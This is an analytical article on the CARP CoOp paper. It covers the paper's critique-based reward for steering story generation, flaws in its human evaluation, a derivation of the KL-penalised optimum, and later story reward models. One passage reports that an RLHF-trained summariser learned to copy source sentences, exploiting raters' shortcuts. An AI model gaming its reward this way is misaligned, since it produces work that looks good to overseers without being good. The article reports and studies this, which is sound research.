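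Default CARP's lead over NeoX is only 0.04 on topics and 0.05 on moral character, both less than one standard error, yet the paper's introduction presents it as an improvement. Results for single labels are even weaker evidence because each system had about 31 readings per label. Two systems would have to differ by roughly 0.25 on one topic for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. NeoX's win on religion may be real, but the paper does not give the numbers needed to tell.

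The true errors are probably larger than those in the table because the formula treats every reading as independent. But the readings came from only 25 people, and some stories had several readers.

It is also unclear how the researchers drew the segments. The calculation assumes a separate random draw for each participant, which would give each segment 1.5 readers on average and leave about a fifth of the 720 with none. But the paper reports the entropy of readers' answers, a measure of how evenly they split, which is informative only when several people answer the same question. Perhaps all 25 people read the same 44 segments. If so, each system's topic score would be based on about seven stories and its moral-character score on about four, and the choice of stories could account for much of the difference between systems.

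### Whether the comparison was fair

The topic test closely resembles CARP CoOp's own reward, which is the log-probability of the intended label among six. Readers had to pick the intended label from the same six. A generator trained for "religion" was therefore rewarded for leaving out anything that suggested family or music, which also helps a reader choose correctly. Default CARP's reward scored one critique at a time, so it contained no such incentive. As far as the paper describes them, the other two systems had no information about the alternative labels. An open question, such as "What is this story about?", would have been a more neutral test.

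The systems also had different amounts of labelled data. On moral character, GeDi and CARP CoOp both trained on stories labelled by GPT-J, while default CARP had only its critiques, none of which addressed moral character. CARP CoOp's lead of 0.17 over default CARP therefore combines the effects of the method and the new data. GeDi is the fairer comparison, and CARP CoOp's lead over it was 0.11, with a standard error of 0.07. On topics, CARP CoOp had a data advantage over GeDi, with 1,000 examples for each of the six topics, while GeDi used a ready-made topic model.

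The paper's headline result is a comparison with NeoX, which its developer, EleutherAI, describes as an autoregressive model trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text. NeoX was trained to continue documents and had no later training in following instructions, although models with such training, including InstructGPT, already existed in 2022. Some of its stories look like continuations of the wrong kind of document. One "neutral" story turns into a multiple-choice quiz about the protagonist's attitude, and one "good" story breaks down into hyphenated text about a pig and a "morality-question". The paper does not print the prompts, so it is hard to judge how much better NeoX could have done with different ones.

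Castricato and colleagues think the comparison favoured NeoX, if anything. It had more than 20 times as many parameters, and its prompt named the desired quality, whereas the trained generators had to express it without being told. They conclude that a large model "is not guaranteed to attend to prompts". The study supports that conclusion for a base model of 2022. But each small generator was trained for 20,000 steps for a single label, which is much more guidance than a line in a prompt.

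The length limit probably hurt NeoX too. The reward-trained generators had learned from five-sentence stories and usually finished within 60 tokens. Most of NeoX's published stories stop mid-sentence, some before anything relevant to the label happens.

The published samples also contain a labelling error. A NeoX text about an accidentally deleted file appears as both a "good" story and an "evil" one. "Evil" is probably right, since the CARP CoOp story beside it in the "evil" list opens with the same words. Whether the error affected the scores is unknown.

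### Limits that the researchers state

Castricato and colleagues called their results an upper bound of sorts because the six topics were clearly separated. That separation also made the readers' task easier, since topics like family and fighting are easy to tell apart. Two of the other captions, "confusing dialogue" and "clunky/confusing word usage", would have been much harder to tell apart, and they are closer to what a writer might want to control.

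The researchers also say that CARP cannot reason over long texts. It learned from short passages paired with comments, so it has no basis for judging whether a plot holds together over a chapter. They suggest writing longer stories segment by segment and adding each new segment to the prompt, which would also let a user change the quality they want in the story partway through, but they did not test this. The method also cannot adapt to an individual editor's taste or handle a critique with several steps, such as a request to change the plot so that a later scene works better.

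In preliminary experiments, the model often confused extreme violence with humour. The paper does not explain why. Critics who find violence funny may have written similar comments about violent and humorous scenes, or the clusters may have been too coarse. Humour was one of the captions but not one of the six topics in the human study, so the study did not test for this problem.

The researchers note that the trained generators wrote more complex language than the simple ROCStories texts they started from, without seeing any stories from the Story-Critique or Moral Stories datasets. Some of that added complexity may have come from the openings. According to the paper, these were also taken from ROCStories, but several of the published stories begin with phrases such as "Lady Pember was", which NeoX and CARP CoOp share and which do not sound as if they came from a corpus of everyday events.

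### Available code, weights and stories

Ecosyste.ms lists EleutherAI's repository, which lacks the reinforcement learning code, under the GPL-3.0 licence. Anyone can use and modify the code, but those who distribute modified versions must release their source under the same terms.

The trained models are harder to find. According to a footnote in the paper, both CARP CoOp models are available, but the footnote has the placeholder "urlredacted" instead of a web address, presumably left over from anonymous peer review. EleutherAI's website lists CARP in its model library. CarperAI had 14 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in June 2026. CARP was not among the ten most recently updated, so if the weights are there, they are among the other four, which nobody had updated since the end of 2022.

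Most of the stories are missing too. The appendix contains 99 of the 720, although the paper states that it contains them all. These 99 cover the three kinds of moral character and one topic, fighting, and none come from GeDi. The paper also omits the participants' individual answers. Anyone checking the study would have to train a new CARP on other critiques, write the reinforcement learning code, generate new stories and recruit new readers.

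## How it differs from standard RLHF reward models, and what came after

CARP CoOp differs from standard RLHF only in its reward model, since both use PPO with a KL penalty for the reinforcement learning step. The closest counterpart is a 2019 experiment in which Ziegler and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model of the same class to continue passages of fiction, using a reward fitted to human comparisons.

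### Story continuations trained on comparisons

The generator received 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote 24 more. Ziegler and colleagues trained one version to be "positive and happy" and another to be "vividly descriptive", which is close to CARP CoOp's imagery label. For each version, hired labelers made 5,000 comparisons, each time picking the best of four continuations of the same excerpt.

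The researchers then compared each version with the original model on 1,024 new excerpts, with three labelers voting on each. The happy version won 88 per cent of the time and the descriptive one 86 per cent. Raising the number of comparisons to 20,000 made little difference.

They also trained a version to write happy text without using human comparisons. Its reward was a classifier's log-odds that a text was a positive Amazon review. CARP CoOp's reward is nearly the same kind, since it also measures how confidently a classifier assigns the wanted label. Both classifiers learned from text written for other purposes. Labelers preferred the version trained on human comparisons in 77 per cent of contexts.

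That result is the most direct evidence on whether a label classifier can replace human comparisons, and it suggests that comparisons work better. The gap might have been smaller with a classifier built on story critiques, which are closer to fiction than product reviews are. Castricato and colleagues did not train a generator on comparisons, so their study doesn't show whether their classifier could replace them.

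### Four differences

| | Standard RLHF reward model | CARP CoOp |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Choices between texts, collected for the purpose | Critiques that readers had already written for authors |
| Loss | Ranking: the chosen text should outscore the others | Matching passages to critiques, then sorting passages by label |
| Output | One overall score | Log-probability of a chosen label |
| Failure to expect | Texts that exploit the raters' habits | Texts that fit the label and are otherwise poor |

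The human comparisons used to train standard RLHF reward models are expensive and noisy. When choosing among four options for sentiment, members of Ziegler and colleagues' team agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time and with the hired labelers only 38 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 25 per cent. CARP's critiques cost nothing extra to collect. Adding a new label took 1,000 examples instead of 5,000 comparisons, but only because CARP had already trained on more than a million story-critique pairs.

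The two losses are similar, but they differ in what makes a candidate correct. Ziegler and colleagues applied a softmax to the scores of four continuations and raised the probability of the one a person had judged best. CARP's training likewise raises the probability of the true critique among 2,048, but that critique is the one somebody wrote about the passage, whether or not the passage is any good.

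A reward model trained on human comparisons learns the raters' shortcuts as well as their preferences. When Ziegler and colleagues applied their method to summarisation, the generator learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96 per cent of Reddit posts and 84 per cent of news articles. The researchers suspected that some labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. With CARP CoOp, the more likely failure is a story that is clearly about fighting but makes little sense, like the one about the angel's punch.

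### Conditioning on a label

It is possible to work out which generator would score best under the shared training objective,

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the generator, π_ref the model it started from and y a finished story. Define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β · [log π*(y) − log π_ref(y) + log Z]. If this expression replaces r(y) in the objective, the π_ref terms cancel and leave

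β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the generator. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the best possible generator. Ziegler and colleagues already gave this formula, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a similar proof. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets it as a Bayesian update in which the original model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and π* is the posterior.

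CARP CoOp's reward is log p(label | y), so exp(r(y)/β) is p(label | y) raised to the power 1/β:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p(label | y)^(1/β).

When β is 1, this is Bayes' rule, and the best generator writes what the original model would write given that the story has the label, according to the classifier. When β is 0.2, the starting value in the published configuration, the exponent is 5, which is equivalent to requiring five independent judges, each with the classifier's probabilities, to all choose the label. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a strong KL penalty gives a modest update, which comes close to treating the evidence as certain as the penalty weakens.

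As an invented example, suppose the original model writes three kinds of story, and the classifier gives them "fighting" probabilities of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05.

| Kind of story | Original model | Best generator, β = 1 | Best generator, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear fight | 5% | 29% | 89% |
| Borderline | 15% | 46% | 11% |
| No fight | 80% | 25% | under 0.001% |

The formula has no term for quality. If two fight stories have the same label probability, the best generator keeps them in the same proportion as the original model did, even if one is much better written. In standard RLHF, exp(r(A) − r(B)) is the odds that people prefer text A to text B, so the best generator shifts towards text that people prefer. CARP CoOp controls an attribute, so the "preference" in the paper's title is only the user's preference for stories with that attribute.

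The formula also doesn't explain why so many of the published fight stories contain a punch. A generator that only conditioned on the label would keep all the variety of the original model's fights. Korbak and colleagues distinguish two sources of error, a badly specified target and a poor approximation to it, and both are possible here.

CARP CoOp's target of 50 nats of drift from the original model may have been too extreme. If a label fits one in twenty of the original model's stories, conditioning on it requires a drift of at most log 20, or 3 nats. Ziegler and colleagues set targets of 6 nats for their descriptive version and 10 for the happy one. A drift of 50 nats corresponds to keeping one story in 5 × 10²¹. With automatic adjustment, β, the weight on the drift penalty, would have kept falling long after the stories fitted the label, and small differences in the classifier's confidence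 would have started to matter. Training raises the odds of a story with a label probability of 0.99 over one with 0.95 by a factor of only 1.2 when β is 0.2, but by a factor of 8 when β is 0.02.

The approximation may also have been poor. Ziegler and colleagues could calculate the optimum for a small model with a known reward, and their generator was still well short of it after two million continuations. Castricato and colleagues' runs used about 1.3 million samples.

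The derivation also helps explain default CARP. In the ideal case, CARP's cosine multiplied by its learned scale s equals the logarithm of p(critique | y)/p(critique) plus a constant, where y is the passage. If the reward was the bare cosine, as the paper's description suggests, the best generator was proportional to π_ref(y) · p(critique | y)^(1/(sβ)). If s were 20 and β were 0.2, for example, the exponent would be only 1/4, far weaker than the exponent of 1 in ordinary conditioning. This again suggests that CARP CoOp gained much from larger rewards.

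GeDi targets a similar distribution without training the generator. Krause and colleagues multiply each candidate token's probability by P(label | text so far)^ω, where the text includes the candidate and ω is greater than 1, then rescale the results to add up to 1. The exponent ω corresponds to 1/β. GeDi has to classify unfinished text, so a quiet opening that will lead to a fight gets a low score, whereas CARP CoOp scores the whole story.

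Korbak and colleagues point out that the simplest method of this family is rejection sampling, which discards unsuitable texts. With CARP CoOp's classifier, one could generate a story from the original model, keep it with probability p(label | story), and otherwise start over. The kept stories would follow exactly the β = 1 distribution. A label that fits one story in twenty would take about twenty attempts per story, which is little compute for a small model writing 60 tokens. Castricato and colleagues did not include this baseline, so their study does not show what reinforcement learning added to the classifier.

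### The case for critiques

One clear advantage of critiques over comparisons is that they can contain reasons. A critique can identify confusing dialogue in a particular passage, which a writer can act on, while a choice among four continuations records only which one was preferred.

The critiques in Story-Critique also seem fairly constructive. Matiana and colleagues ran a toxicity detector with a deliberately low threshold over the negative responses in their dataset and in WritingPrompts. It flagged 3 per cent of the Story-Critique responses as potentially insulting, compared with 17 per cent of those in WritingPrompts.

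CARP CoOp uses little of the information in these critiques because it reduces each one to one of six labels. For example, a reader's explanation of why a fight scene fails is labelled "fighting". The published configuration includes a switch for minimising the score instead of maximising it, which would let a user train a generator away from a fault such as "info-dump". Such a reward would be much closer to a preference about quality, since few readers enjoy an info-dump. Castricato and colleagues report no experiment of this kind.

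### CarperAI and trlX

Castricato was interested in critiques before he was interested in RLHF. In a 2024 interview, Interconnects' *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, he said he had at first wanted to use critiques only for evaluation. He tried PPO with critiques in 2021, but the tools were not ready; the TRL library was buggy and seemed abandoned.

According to EleutherAI, Castricato finished a project on preference learning in late 2021 and noticed that nobody in open-source AI was trying to build models like InstructGPT. He set out to build CarperAI in mid-spring 2022, and it grew to 13 full-time staff and more than 40 volunteers within about eight months.

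Castricato and Havrilla copied TRL to add support for DeepSpeed, a library for training across many GPUs, and planned to merge the change back. They concluded that engineers would need a complete rewrite, which became trlX, CarperAI's best-known product. CarperAI later joined the company Stability AI, and Castricato returned to EleutherAI in the summer of 2023.

The CARP CoOp paper credits TRL, not trlX. Its runs needed only one GPU, whereas CarperAI used about 100 to run PPO on models with 70 to 100 billion parameters. After ChatGPT was released, interest in trlX grew rapidly. Much of it came from bloggers with small models, although the library was designed for companies with large clusters.

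Castricato also told Interconnects that the secret of good PPO results was early stopping, which meant starting 300 runs, stopping 99 per cent of them, and keeping the few that looked promising. The CARP CoOp paper does not report how many runs its generators were chosen from.

### Story reward models in 2026

Later researchers returned to comparisons, but between stories. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) used upvotes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts. They paired stories written for the same prompt and treated the one with more upvotes as the winner. They kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later, so that it hadn't won by having more time to collect votes. They also balanced the lengths, because the winner had been the longer story in 65 per cent of pairs. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

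The best reward model trained on these pairs, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with 8 billion parameters, picked the winner 78 per cent of the time. The best general-purpose model they tried as a judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, managed 73 per cent. (That model dates from early 2025, so current judges may well do better.)

Upvotes measure overall appeal, but named qualities account for part of it. Fein and colleagues extracted 32 features from the pairs, such as witty dialogue and detailed inner thoughts. A linear model using only these features was right 61 per cent of the time, which is better than guessing but well below 78 per cent. Controlling a few attributes would therefore capture only some of what readers like.

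Fein and colleagues did not use their reward model for reinforcement learning, and one of their results suggests caution about doing so. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked people to compare the stories that the reward model ranked best and worst. People preferred the top-ranked story only 56.4 per cent of the time. In reinforcement learning, the reward model would also score machine-written stories, so this figure is more relevant than the 78 per cent on Reddit stories.

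*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test of 1,133 items, in which a model has to pick the best of four stories. Guessing would score 25 per cent. GPT-4o, the best existing judge, scored 66.3 per cent, and several general-purpose reward models scored below 25 per cent. Existing reward models did particularly badly when a human wrote the best story and language models wrote the others.

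The researchers then trained a reward model, StoryReward, on about 100,000 pairs. The version based on Qwen3-8B scored 75.0 per cent, but the one based on Llama scored 61.4 per cent, below GPT-4o. Only about 6,000 of the pairs compare two human-written stories using readership figures. Another 30,000 pair a human story with a deliberately worsened rewrite, and 10,000 pair two machine-written continuations, one produced with access to the human original and one without. The rest, apparently more than half, are machine-written pairs that a language model judged. Xia and colleagues checked their assumptions about the rewrites and continuations on 20 samples each.

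StoryReward was used to choose the best of 16 finished stories, which requires no further training of the generator. In human rankings, it lost fewer than 30 per cent of its head-to-head comparisons with other reward models.

In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning. Their reward model writes an analysis of two stories before choosing between them. They started with more than 4,000 pairs that professional screenwriters had judged without giving reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reasons, and the researchers kept about 1,400 analyses in which it agreed with the screenwriter regardless of which story was shown first. They trained the reward model to imitate these analyses, then trained it on further pairs with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

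The 32-billion-parameter version was right on 68.3 per cent of 500 expert-judged pairs, against 54.1 per cent for a Bradley–Terry model of the same size. The researchers then used it to train a 72-billion-parameter story generator. The generator wrote several stories for each prompt, one of which served as a reference. Each of the others received +1 if the reward model ranked it above the reference and −1 if not. Because this reward has only two possible values, it is even more discrete than CARP CoOp's.

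In comparisons on 300 prompts, human evaluators preferred the trained generator to the model it started from 72.4 per cent of the time and to Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.1 per cent of the time. When the researchers changed only the reward model, the generator trained with written analysis won 62.7 per cent of comparisons against the one trained with a Bradley–Terry reward. Castricato and colleagues did not run a preference test of this kind.

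The two groups disagree about whether written reasoning helps. In Fein and colleagues' experiments, a reward model that only named the better story reached 78 per cent accuracy, and adding reasoning lowered this to 72. Their comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better, because Li and colleagues did not train a version that chose between two stories without reasoning. Li and colleagues' advantage over the Bradley–Terry model might therefore come partly from reading both stories together. But Fein and colleagues taught their model only to imitate GPT-4.1's explanations, while Li and colleagues also rewarded correct verdicts, which added 5 points, so reasoning may help only after that second stage.

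Like CARP, all three projects rely on story-specific data, and Li and colleagues brought back written reasons, although a language model wrote them. None kept the two encoders. CARP has to compress a passage into a single vector before comparing it with a critique, whereas a model that reads two stories together can compare their details directly. The newer reward models also judge overall quality, so they do not let users choose which label to score a story against, as CARP CoOp does. Fein and colleagues suggest expert critiques as a better source of data than upvotes, so human critiques may return.

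Researchers have also used contrastive learning in ordinary reward models. *Improving Discriminative Capability of Reward Models in RLHF Using Contrastive Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) added a contrastive loss to the usual ranking loss and reported better generalisation and more stable training. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) shares only the word "contrastive" with CARP, since its method trains a model directly on human preferences, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.
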